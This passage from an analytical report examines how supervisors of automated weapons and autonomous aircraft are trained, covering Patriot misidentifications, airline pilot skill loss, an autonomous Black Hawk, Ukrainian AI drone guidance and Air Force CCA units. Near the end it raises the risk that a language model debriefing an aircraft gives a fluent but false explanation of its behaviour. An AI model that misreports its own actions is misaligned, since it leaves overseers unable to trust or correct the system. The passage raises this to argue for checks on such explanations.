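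These explanations are compatible with Hawley's, since a supervisor is there to handle equipment failures. A more useful question is whether a better-prepared crew could have acted differently with the same equipment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have known that the IFF was unreliable, that some codes were missing, and that the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were loose. It could also have asked whether the track was where returning aircraft normally descend. That would have taken agent knowledge as well as some aeronautical and tactical knowledge. But the crew had a minute, a poor view of the airspace and a symbol indicating that it was under attack, and a much better crew might have fired too. The case for training is stronger for the F/A-18 shootdown, at least on Hawley's account, because the director only had to know which mode the batteries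 were in.

Flying skill would not have helped either crew, and pilots also misidentify aircraft. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, and people familiar with the matter blamed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

### The training Hawley wanted and what the Army did

In October 2004 Hawley's team recommended to Vane that the Army redefine operators' roles to give them real oversight of the system, and that it re-examine how much expertise the job takes. Hawley's team considers oversight real when operators use conscious problem solving to decide whether to shoot, rather than going along with the computer.

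The proposed training has two stages. Crews would first build routine expertise, for operations in which everything works. This requires a proper analysis of the job, well-chosen scenarios, clear standards, qualified instructors, enough time, and thorough feedback after each exercise. Crews would then build on it to develop adaptive expertise, the ability to cope with unreliable automation and confusing events. The Defense Science Board likewise wanted complex simulations that included surprises.

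Hawley later put more weight on practice with "tough cases" and on letting trust grow with experience, so a crew learns when the system is reliable and when it needs checking. The aim is not simply to make crews suspicious, because a crew that insists on checking everything could be overwhelmed during a mass missile attack.

The Army did accept that the system can be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change, and it added oversight to firing decisions. Instructors began to teach with incidents like those of 2003 and to show trainees how to query the computer's classification of a track. By 2016 the Army was testing new software intended to improve identification and reduce false tracks, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

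But as of 2017 the Army had not made the training much longer, and it had added new material to old courses instead of redesigning them. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. These incidents are the best evidence for Hawley's view that the remaining problem was a lack of expertise, but he does not say how many there were, and the software was also changing.

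Patriot soldiers also put understanding of the system first. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators for an Army-sponsored study. They asked the soldiers to rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission, with eight points for the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9 points. Difficulty combining information to keep track of the situation came next, at 5.6. Accepting the computer's recommendations without thinking averaged only 3.0.

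Over-trust may have persisted despite the low score, because people who trust a machine too much are unlikely to notice it. The warrant officers who serve as Patriot's technical specialists worried about over-trust more than other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues suspected that knowing more about the system made people more aware of this risk, but their groups were too small to test the idea. The crew members they interviewed as operators averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 for the trainers.

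### Which skills airline pilots lose

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend years watching automation do it. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer showed that different flying skills fade at different speeds without practice. People who learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but became significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

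*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined whether automation has a similar effect on people who never stop flying. The study tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. During a visit of about five hours to a NASA centre, each pilot flew arrivals, landing approaches and missed approaches in a full simulator while the researchers switched off different parts of the automation. A copilot working with the researchers did routine tasks when asked but gave no advice.

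The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, though only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) off. Without these aids, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses, seven of 48 speeds and five of 48 altitudes on the arrival. With the autopilot on, they strayed from no courses, four speeds and one altitude, but the differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble on the missed approach, a busy phase in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away, and strayed from 12 of 32 speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions.

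Keeping track of the flight was harder. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but four did not set the right course for the final approach, seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, three went below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one completed the exercise without any of these errors. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

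The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that tell a crew when an instrument has failed, and then introduced three faults.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Result | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 75% strayed from their altitude | 81% |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 38% strayed from their heading | 56% |
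| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning | 94% |

Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but they often failed to work out what it was before it affected the flight. In the airspeed case, half of them set off the stall warning four or more times. This warning shakes the control column when the aircraft is flying too slowly to stay up. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, airline pilots had the same difficulty as Patriot crews, whose drills did not prepare them for an unfamiliar track.

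Attention may explain part of the fading. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds were on something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 per cent of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots lose these skills when they stop following what the automation is doing. But they tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much anyone had lost, and people whose minds wander easily may always have been worse at these tasks. Aviation researchers were still citing the experiment in 2025 as evidence that the pattern from the 1970s holds in modern cockpits.

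### When the supervisor cannot take the controls

An airline pilot who distrusts the autopilot can switch it off and fly by hand, a skill that pilots retain fairly well. This keeps the aircraft safe while the crew works out what is wrong. A Reaper crew can do the same, but the supervisor of a YFQ-44A can only give the aircraft another command. Similarly, a Patriot crew can hold fire, change mode or abort a missile, but cannot steer it.

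A good fallback command can still give the supervisor time, as Search's pre-planned heading did, but a fallback can be dangerous in the wrong circumstances, as with Cantwell's outdated holding plan. The supervisor therefore has to do some diagnosis before acting, whereas an airline pilot can often take the controls first and diagnose afterwards. This supervisor has no use for the airline pilots' most durable skill and relies mostly on the ones that seem to fade.

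The same applies to weapons. A flight lead who has to consent to a CCA's attack could end up in the same position as the Patriot crew that, in the British account, decided to fire on the Tornado. The crew's consent gave little protection because they had only the computer's classification to go on and had learned to trust it.

Supervisors who cannot fly their aircraft by hand also lose a way of practising. The airline pilots kept their minds on the flight better when they flew manually, but the regular manual control that Bainbridge recommended is impossible with many autonomous aircraft. Casner and colleagues propose more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, perhaps on computer-based simulators, or more active monitoring of the automation, though they doubt how far people can improve at monitoring. Simulators should suit CCA supervisors well, since a laptop or tablet is easier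 to reproduce than a cockpit. Inventing faults for them to practise on is harder. Hawley warns that extreme situations, in which a skilled person is most needed, are the most difficult to train for, and the airline results suggest that rehearsing a few known failures does little to prepare people for unknown ones.

Flying hours, by which the Army graded its Shadow units, would be a poor measure of whether such practice was working. The 747 pilots had averaged more than 600 hours in the previous year, and most still lost track of the flight when the computer stopped tracking it.

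## The autonomous Black Hawk and the Army's new drone specialists

In August 2025, an Army National Guard sergeant with no aviation background learned in less than an hour to direct a Black Hawk helicopter from a tablet. Patriot crews and airline pilots needed their expertise mainly when the automation failed. If the automation is good enough and an hour's lesson is sufficient, much of what flight schools teach drone operators may be unnecessary.

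### What the sergeant did

The helicopter was Sikorsky's Optionally Piloted Vehicle, a Black Hawk that can fly with or without a pilot. Sikorsky, a Lockheed Martin company, took it to Northern Strike 25-2, a large military exercise in Michigan. According to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025), the soldier, a sergeant first class (a senior enlisted rank), was the first to plan and carry out missions with the aircraft independently. Fletcher (2025), in *Guardsman learns to fly autonomous Black Hawk in less than an hour*, reports that the soldier had never worked in aviation. Lockheed Martin did not name him, describe his usual job or explain what the lesson covered.

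The company divided the trials into three exercises, which involved several kinds of work. People other than the one with the tablet did some of that work.

| Task | Person with the tablet | Software | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resupply and parachute drops | Planned the flight from a Coast Guard boat 70 nautical miles away, then ordered oval patterns over Lake Huron | Flew the route and the patterns | Soldiers aboard made two drops from different altitudes |
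| Sling loads | Directed the helicopter as it carried a 2,900-pound water trailer | Held a hover for the trailer, and six times for rocket launch tubes | Soldiers attached the trailer |
| Simulated medical evacuation | Directed the helicopter from inside it | Flew to a rough landing site | The crew of a piloted Black Hawk received the patient |

The MATRIX software provides flight autonomy. The operator draws a route on the touchscreen, before take-off or in the field, and can change it during the flight. The helicopter follows the route without needing constant contact with the operator and avoids some obstacles by itself. It can also go to a point and hover there at a chosen height, and it starts up and shuts down at the touch of a button, according to The War Zone's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test In U.S. Military Exercise*. This is close to the smartphone-like simplicity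 that Jensen wants for the CCA. But MATRIX, unlike an agent, did not choose how to accomplish the mission, so the sergeant had fewer surprising decisions to judge.

The sling loads are the best argument for using a novice. A pilot has to hover over a spot he or she cannot see, usually while a crew chief leans out of the helicopter to give directions. Ramsey Bentley, who handles business development for Sikorsky's advanced programmes, told The War Zone that pilots take years to learn to do this. The sergeant did not have to learn this skill, one of the hardest in flying, because MATRIX holds a ten-foot hover when the operator asks for one. Bentley also said that people on the ground had found the helicopter steadier than with a human pilot. He was promoting the aircraft and gave no measurements, but holding a fixed position is the kind of task computers do well.

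### The pilot in the cockpit

A safety pilot was aboard every flight because the exercise took place in civil airspace and FAA rules restrict where uncrewed aircraft can fly. The Watch's *Pilot-optional UH-60 Black Hawk tested at U.S. military exercise* (2025) also reports that the law required the pilot. Lockheed Martin left this out of its announcement, which described the helicopter as "fully under the control" of the soldier. Neither the company nor The War Zone reported whether the pilot ever had to intervene.

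The pilot may have done very little, since the software can keep the helicopter in the air unaided. The Aviationist's *U.S. Soldier Takes Control of Autonomous Black Hawk During Northern Strike 25-2* (2025) reports that the same helicopter flew with nobody aboard at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in 2022. But a pilot in the cockpit can also watch the weather, listen to the radio, notice other aircraft and reject a bad instruction. The exercise therefore showed that a novice can direct the helicopter while a pilot is there to help, but not that the novice could manage without one.

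Lockheed Martin mentions no jamming, simulated enemy fire, equipment failure or conflict with other air traffic in its account. The only other aircraft it describes is the Black Hawk in the medical evacuation, which had its own pilots. The company also does not say who obtained clearance to use the airspace, checked the weather, or calculated whether the helicopter could lift the trailer with the fuel it was carrying. If the sergeant did none of this, he had less to learn than someone running a real resupply flight. Several of the Army's drone accidents began with mistakes in this kind of preparation.

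Software could take over more of the preparation too. Bentley said the helicopter already runs through its preflight checks as a pilot would. In April 2025 Sikorsky and another company, Rain, tested software for fighting wildfires. People chose a general area to search, and the software found the fire with a heat-sensing camera, worked out an approach and released the water. This mission autonomy relieved the operator of some tactical decisions as well as the flying.

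Sikorsky's next version, the U-Hawk, can fly more than 1,600 nautical miles or stay airborne for up to 14 hours. It has no cockpit, so nobody aboard could take the controls. The soldier with the tablet, or someone that soldier could reach in time, would have to handle anything the software cannot.

### Has AI guidance shortened training in Ukraine?

In Ukraine, drone operators who quickly learned to use automated functions have used them in combat. Many of Ukraine's drones are small first-person-view aircraft, which the pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. They are harder to fly than ordinary camera drones because the pilot has to control pitch, roll, yaw and throttle continuously. Jamming often cuts the drone's link to the pilot on the final approach.

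AI guidance takes over that last stretch. The pilot flies to the area, finds and confirms a target, then flips a switch. The software tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses contact. Kateryna Bondar wrote in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) that soldiers could learn to use such features in 30 minutes to a day, while training had once taken extensive flight hours. Bondar based the shorter time on a conversation with a Ukrainian military drone instructor. ZIR System, a manufacturer, likewise says operators can learn the basics of its targeting kit in a day, but expects them to improve with practice.

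Bondar also reports that guidance raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, which are estimates from interviews rather than results from a controlled trial. The figures also overstate the benefit for highly skilled pilots, who succeed 30–50 per cent of the time by hand, according to front-line operators in the same study. Guidance would still help those pilots, but it would help beginners much more, as one would expect if it mainly replaces flying skill.

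A Ukrainian serviceman named Bohdan, whose unit tested AI targeting, was less impressed. He told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. By contrast, Bondar describes a widely used system that can strike targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. They may be describing different products, or Bondar's figure may come from tests in easier conditions than those at the front.

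Learning the whole job takes much longer than learning to use the guidance. For *Teaching the humans in the loop*, Matlack and Gill (2026) interviewed Ukrainian trainers, manufacturers and military units in the third quarter of 2025. Soldiers first complete 51 days of general military training. At the training centre whose staff were interviewed, future drone operators then spend five weeks learning about different systems. The Azov corps, one of the units known for good drone training, adds three to four weeks on a particular type of drone. Finally, new pilots shadow front-line crews, and the interviewee in charge of this stage considered it the most important.

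The two sets of figures are compatible. Half an hour may be enough to learn how to lock on to a target, but someone still has to fly the drone to the target, recognise it and avoid being found by the enemy. Bondar reports that Ukrainian schools teach both manual and automated flight. The evidence supports a much shorter lesson in locking on, but Matlack and Gill do not compare courses with and without AI guidance, so their study cannot establish whether AI guidance has shortened the training as a whole.

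Matlack and Gill also heard repeatedly that up to 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. They attribute this estimate to an interview with someone at a drone manufacturer, which has an interest in blaming operators when its product fails. They also count experience and adaptability, not just hand flying, as part of the pilot's contribution. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that drones with machine learning still needed a person to identify targets and help the software cope with new surroundings, which is a reason to expect experience and adaptability to matter.

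On long flights, other people may supply the knowledge that the operator lacks. Ukraine's long-range attack drones usually follow routes with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defences. An operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, told Bondar that for each mission he receives a 15-to-20-page plan, written by analysts he does not know, with minute-by-minute instructions, satellite images and details of air defences. The drone can fly parts of the route by itself, but the operator still has to guide most of the final approach, allowing for wind and obstacles such as pipes. The planners now supply much of the aeronautical and tactical knowledge, so the operator's training alone does not show how much knowledge the mission requires.

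Ukraine's results also come mostly from expendable aircraft. A cheap drone can be an excellent weapon even if it misses a quarter of its targets, but nobody would put a casualty on a helicopter that failed that often. A short course may therefore be a reasonable risk when training drone operators but reckless when training people to supervise an autonomous helicopter.

### The Army creates new specialists

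The US Army has partly accepted the idea that flying a small drone is a basic skill. All its new recruits are now introduced to drones, and soldiers in many jobs can fly the smaller ones. But the Army has also created two specialties for people who do much more with drones.

The first is the tactical unmanned aircraft system specialist, coded 15X. Capt. Jacob Bickus of the Army's drone team told DVIDS that the 15X combines operating, maintenance and planning, which earlier Army specialties separated. Students take a 15-week course at Fort Huachuca in Arizona, according to *The Army’s new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026). More than 250 had graduated by the end of August 2026. Col. Michael Gourgues, whose brigade runs the training, expected to have trained 770 by the end of the year and said the Army planned for 2,000 to 3,000 in total.

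In 2015 the Army's enlisted drone operators spent at least 20 weeks on a common course and training for one type of drone. Students now learn to operate and repair many types in less time. This somewhat supports the view that flying takes less teaching than it did, although the drones have also changed. The Army also replaced the flight physical with the ordinary medical standard for airborne soldiers.

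The Army's training for drone specialists still includes aeronautical knowledge. Gourgues said that operators of larger drones have to understand air traffic control, weather and flight regulations because their aircraft share the sky with jets and helicopters. This is why the specialty belongs to the aviation branch, even though many graduates will serve with ground units. Instructors still disagree about how to divide the course between airspace and small first-person-view drones.

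Gourgues wants graduates to be able to learn to use an unfamiliar drone within hours, since they may have to work with about 30 kinds. In that respect, the sergeant at Northern Strike did what the Army now expects of a specialist. But Gourgues says soldiers outside the specialty can fly the smaller drones too. In his view, a 15X differs from them in being able to advise a commander on how to use those drones to get the result the commander wants.

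The second specialty is the 390A robotics technician, a warrant officer who works with robots on land and water as well as in the air. Military Times reports that the first ten joined the specialty in a ceremony at the Army's special warfare school in North Carolina. Candidates take a 19-week course in which they build drones that can navigate without GPS or radio. Graduates program, repair and adapt robots, and advise commanders of brigades and special forces groups.

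Special operations leaders first had their school teach soldiers to operate robots as an additional skill. Maj. Gen. Jason Slider, who commanded the school, said in Task & Purpose's *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS* that one such course could not prepare people for the mental work of managing the technology and fitting it into operations. Chief Warrant Officer 5 Jerry Brown later said that the work could not be an extra job for someone on a Special Forces team.

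The same school trains operators and integrators separately. Operators learn to fly, deploy and maintain robots. Integrators take an 18-week course in subjects such as networks, sensors, machine learning and radio interference, so they can modify a system when the standard version does not work. Wasickanin (2026) reports in *Forging Overmatch* that the integrators' course ends with two weeks against an opposing force that is free to choose its own moves. This is closer to a test of judgement than anything Lockheed Martin described at Northern Strike.

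These choices do not prove that the longer training works. Both specialties are new, and the Army has not published results comparing their members with soldiers who had a short course. A career field also helps an army promote and retain people, regardless of how much they need to know. Most of the drones a 15X will handle are also harder to direct than the autonomous Black Hawk.

### Issuing commands and employing the aircraft

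Maj. Lucas Ziller, an infantry officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the Army still needs skilled soldiers, but that artificial intelligence "changes the nature of their expertise." Ziller was the operations officer of a battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division during a deployment to the Middle East. At one launch site, a single computer could take in 20 sensor feeds at once. Software sorted the data first, but soldiers had to check its most important detections, spot false alarms, resolve conflicting reports and keep the network running. They spent less effort on flying and more on deciding what the information meant and who should receive it.

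This is one officer's experience, and Ziller gives no figures for how well differently trained soldiers performed. Much of the work concerns sensors and networks more than aircraft. Ziller thinks flying skill is losing its value for small drones, and he wants specialists in infantry and armoured units to run them. He would still leave larger drones, which are much smaller than a Black Hawk, with aviation personnel because of their maintenance, launch and recovery, and use of airspace.

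Ziller also wants commanders to know when to trust, question or override a machine's recommendation. They would not have to operate every system themselves, so a commander could know less than the sergeant about the tablet and still need to know more about what the aircraft can do.

The sergeant learned to issue commands, but to use the helicopter well he would also have to decide whether to send it at all. If he ordered it to bring water to a unit on a hot afternoon, the heat would reduce the weight it could lift, and hovering while soldiers attached or released the load could reveal their position to the enemy. It might be better to send half the load, wait until dark or use a truck. The tablet makes these orders easy to give, but an hour's lesson in using it would not teach him which to choose.

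Bentley envisions dividing the responsibility further in future operations. One soldier who is not a pilot loads the mission and sends the helicopter off, and another takes command when it arrives. If the second soldier finds the landing site under fire, he or she has to know whether the helicopter has enough fuel to wait, where else it can land, and whether another unit's artillery is firing across the new route. The software might calculate whether there is enough fuel, but the soldier would need some aeronautical and tactical knowledge, or quick access to someone who has it, to answer the other two questions.

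Sikorsky and the Army could test this fairly cheaply by repeating the exercise with a closed landing site, a jammed link and an instrument fault that the operator does not expect. The safety pilot would stay aboard but intervene only to prevent an accident. Recording each time the safety pilot stepped in, and why, would show which parts of a pilot's knowledge the operator still needed.

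## Collaborative Combat Aircraft: how the first crews are chosen and trained

The US Air Force has started with experienced tacticians who work beside the engineers writing the software, whereas the Army National Guard put a beginner in charge of its autonomous helicopter. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered its first two CCA designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, into production. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wants at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). The first should arrive around the end of the decade, so the service has only a few years to choose their supervisors and decide what to teach them.

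### A unit that began with two pilots

The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is working out how to use the aircraft before ordinary squadrons receive it. The unit was formally established in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Its commander, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, told the Air & Space Forces Association panel in February 2026 that it had started almost three years earlier with two people. Jensen was a Reaper pilot, and the other founder, who goes by the call sign Shotgun McCauley, flew the F-35. Both had taught at the Weapons School, where the Air Force trains its tactics experts, and had worked in operational testing, which examines whether new equipment is useful in combat.

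Their backgrounds were complementary. A Reaper pilot has experience directing a distant aircraft through a data link, and an F-35 pilot knows the formations that a CCA is supposed to join. No one, including them, had supervised an agent in combat.

The Air Force gave the unit a brief covering organisation, training, staffing and facilities as well as tactics. Jensen estimates that new equipment typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach combat units. The unit is trying to cut that to two or three, so its operators work with the prototypes while engineers are still testing how the aircraft fly, and they talk to the software companies almost every day.

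Jensen's team treats the mission autonomy much like a student pilot. The team first makes sure that the software can stay in its assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft, then sets harder tasks as it gains confidence in the software. This must be a very good way to acquire agent knowledge, because the operators see the software's early mistakes and hear from the engineers how they fixed them.

The first crews' experience will be hard to pass on. Someone who joins a CCA squadron in 2030 will receive a more finished product and will not have seen its early versions fail. Bainbridge's concern that pioneers have skills their successors lack applies in two ways here, because the unit's founders know how to fly and have also watched the software develop.

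### What the unit did in April and July 2026

The unit first operated the YFQ-44A itself in the week of 5 to 12 April 2026. The aircraft flew from Anduril's test site in southern California to Edwards Air Force Base, where the airmen took over at a simulated forward base with little infrastructure. They checked the aircraft before and after each flight, loaded and unloaded weapons, and gave the aircraft tasks while it taxied and flew. They used the laptop to start each flight, send new orders in the air, and handle the data afterwards.

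Jensen said in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that every sortie had "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" in control. That makes the exercise better evidence than a company demonstration, but the airmen had expert help. Anduril technicians worked on the aircraft with them, and a flight test squadron arranged support from the rest of the base, including radio frequencies that would not clash, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026). The Air Force does not appear to have published the operators' previous jobs, how long they had trained, or how often they had to correct the aircraft.

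Anduril said that the flights needed only a handful of maintainers with a few days of training. This training is probably not comparable to the Black Hawk sergeant's one-hour lesson, though both were short. An airman shown checking an inert missile was a master sergeant, a senior enlisted rank that takes many years to reach. A few days may be enough for people who already know how to maintain and arm aircraft to learn a new one, but that is weak evidence of how long a recruit would need.

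The YFQ-42A missed the April exercise because General Atomics was still resolving the cause of an accident. Both types took part in the next one, from 20 to 24 July at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the main base for the Reaper. *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials* (Rogoway and Altman, 2026) reports that military operators led the work on the ground and in the air. The unit had just returned from trying similar operations in the Pacific with the MQ-28, a Boeing drone developed for Australia. After working with three types in a few months, the unit should be able to tell which lessons apply to autonomous jets in general and which apply only to one company's product.

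The aircraft at Creech also flew with crewed aircraft in the local airspace. Officers from the Air Force's independent test centre watched, and their commander, Brig. Gen. Jesse Friedel, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests collaborative combat aircraft at Creech AFB* that data from such exercises could inform fielding decisions much earlier than usual. The observers could also record which operators did well and what training they had received. This would help settle the argument over pilots and non-pilots, because everyone would be using the same aircraft and software.

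### What the person ordered and what the software worked out

In the exercises, operators on the ground gave the aircraft its tasks. Other flights in 2026 tested control from a fighter and the release of a weapon. The Air Force has explained fairly clearly how people and software divided the work in some of these flights, but not in the one that attracted the most attention.

| Flight | What the person did | What the software did |
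|---|---|---|
| F-22 with an MQ-20 stand-in, reported in February | Ordered tactical manoeuvres, new waypoints, combat air patrols and simulated attacks | Flew the aircraft and carried out each task |
| YFQ-44A at Edwards, April | Loaded a plan, started taxi and take-off, and sent new orders during flight | Taxied, took off and flew the mission |
| YFQ-44A missile firing, by July | Decided to release the weapon and set the limits for using it | Carried out the firing sequence within those limits |
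| F-22 with a YFQ-44A, October | Sent "high-level directives" to one aircraft | Interpreted them and performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |

The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes the February flight, a rehearsal in which the F-22 carried the control equipment that the Air Force intends to field and the MQ-20 substituted for a CCA. In October an F-22 pilot commanded an actual CCA. Stassis reports that the Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback, the player who calls the plays in American football.

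The Air Force has not disclosed how broad the orders were, but their breadth matters for training. "Patrol between these two points" and "protect that tanker" are both high-level instructions. A pilot who orders the patrol has already decided where the aircraft should be and leaves only the flying to the software. To protect the tanker, the software must also choose a position and decide which approaching aircraft are threats, so the pilot needs to know how it makes those choices. A pilot who could safely supervise the patrol might need much more training before supervising the tanker's defense.

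In a test, a YFQ-44A released an unarmed AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target. A person decided to release it, and this will remain the rule, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The aircraft then carried out the firing steps within limits that the pilot had set. The person therefore has to make two tactical judgements, first about the limits and then about the target. If the limits are too loose, the aircraft might fire after the situation has changed, and if they are too tight, it might not fire in time.

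According to ExecutiveGov, the October flight involved the experimental unit and two test organisations, the 412th Test Wing and the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron. The F-22 pilot probably came from one of the test organisations and had more preparation than a pilot in an ordinary squadron would get. The pilot also directed only one aircraft, which avoids most of the difficulty of managing several. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November the companies flew CCAs in formation with each other and practised fighting aircraft beyond visual range, using Shield AI's software.

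### The first large exercise

Two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew from Creech to Florida at the start of December 2026 for Emerald Flag, a large exercise run from Eglin Air Force Base. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, had said in September that the CCAs would join older and newer crewed fighters in a simulated attack on an enemy's air power. It would be the first live test of the whole chain, though a small one. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) described the trip on 3 December, when the aircraft had only just arrived, so there are no results yet.

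The journey tested the people as well as the aircraft. It covered about 1,785 miles, and the jets cannot refuel in the air. The FAA restricts where uncrewed aircraft may fly, so the Air Force would have needed special clearances, and crewed aircraft almost certainly went along to keep watch. Someone had to plan the route and fuel, account for the weather, and decide what to do if a jet could not reach Florida. This work required the aeronautical knowledge that flight schools teach, even though nobody needed to move a control stick.

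Bartlett expects crews to learn whether the radio and the target-designation button work properly, and he considers what they learn about trust just as valuable. Many more people than those commanding the autonomous jets need to trust them. Jensen described a strike force of 150 aircraft in which the autonomous jets have their own block of altitudes. Every other pilot has to be confident that these jets will stay in their block, and that one going home will not cut through someone else's. The Air Force will therefore have to teach pilots who will never command a CCA something about the agents that fly them.

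### Short calls depend on a shared playbook

Pilots moved from controlling every detail of a CCA to giving it short "plays". Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the acquisition programme, said they did so because they had come to trust the software in simulation and wanted less information, especially when they had demanding tasks of their own.

A pilot who looks at less because the software has proved reliable is using attention well, but one who does so for lack of time could miss a mistake. Since the two look alike to an observer, an instructor could tell them apart by making the software do something wrong during a busy moment and seeing whether the pilot noticed. Helfrich did not say whether anyone had tried this.

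A play in a team sport can be called quickly because the whole team has already learned it. A pilot who calls a play for a CCA likewise needs to know where the aircraft will go, what it will do if the enemy disrupts the plan, and how to call it off. Jensen's comparison of the tablet with a smartphone applies only to operating the tablet. Pilots would still need to learn the plays, and writing a playbook of tactics for the aircraft is one of his unit's main jobs.

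The tablet does not yet seem to be that simple. On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, also used the telephone as a model of a complex device that is easy to operate. He presented this as something the Air Force still had to achieve, and warned that pilots could be overwhelmed by data, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. If the designers don't make the tablet simple enough, its users will need more training.

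### Squadrons without fixed specialties

The Air Force calls its planned CCA units autonomous fighter squadrons. It normally gives each job in a squadron to people with a particular specialty code, such as 18X for drone pilots. Jensen said in February 2026 that the new squadrons would not require a particular code at first, while his unit worked out whether the job needed its own specialty.

In April 2024, Lt. Gen. David Harris, who led the Air Force's long-term planning, thought that several specialties might merge. Getting data from an uncrewed jet during a mission could take someone who was part data analyst, part intelligence officer and part mechanic, and another job might combine the work of an intelligence officer and a pilot (*Will Unmanned Collaborative Combat Aircraft Mean Airmen Need New AFSCs?*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024). The Army's 15X drone specialty is a similar combination.

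As of early December 2026, the Air Force does not appear to have announced who the crews will be. Search wrote in September that Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the fighter force, had drafted three volumes of flying operations manuals for the CCA. For most Air Force aircraft, the three volumes cover training, standards for evaluating crews, and operating procedures. If the new manuals follow that pattern, the Air Force may have drafted training requirements for the crews before deciding who they will be.

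The Air Force has good reason to wait before deciding which backgrounds suit the job. If it had reserved the job for pilots from the start, as it did with the Predator, it would again have had no one to compare them with. A mixed squadron can show whether an intelligence officer or a maintainer does each task as well as a pilot, but only if the unit records how people perform and has enough people from each background.

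Waiting to create a CCA specialty could also leave the first squadrons dependent on people borrowed from other careers, who would take their knowledge of the software with them when they went back. The Air Force took years to replace borrowed pilots with 18X officers, and a CCA specialty could take as long to build.

### Asking software why it did something

Pilots trust a human wingman partly because they know they can question him or her in the debrief, says Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, an F/A-18 pilot who teaches tactics to US Navy aviators, in UAS Vision's *US Navy Fighter Pilots Need to Gain Trust in Pilotless Wingmen*. He says the wings on a pilot's chest also show others that the pilot has been through standard training and will behave predictably.

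A CCA cannot answer in that way. Jensen's unit is working with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, on ways to debrief one, and he hopes a language model can explain what the aircraft did. Helfrich's office runs the mission autonomy in simulation in its laboratory, and is finding out which commands and parts of the software's logic it can extract for debriefing. Helfrich considers the debriefing tool part of the weapon system and as necessary as the aircraft.

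Such a tool would have to distinguish several kinds of error. Suppose a CCA turned away from an enemy fighter that its pilot had told it to attack. It may have failed to detect the fighter, detected it but rated the attack as too risky, or tried to attack but been unable to turn fast enough. The order may also have been unclear, in which case the remedy could be to teach the pilot to give better orders instead of changing the software.

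A language model can also produce a fluent explanation that is not the real one, and a crew that believed it would misunderstand how the aircraft behaves. The explanation would be more reliable if it came from a record of what the aircraft had detected and which options it had considered. Crews could also test an explanation in simulation. If the jet is said to have turned away because of a missile site, they could rerun the flight without the site and see whether the jet still turns.

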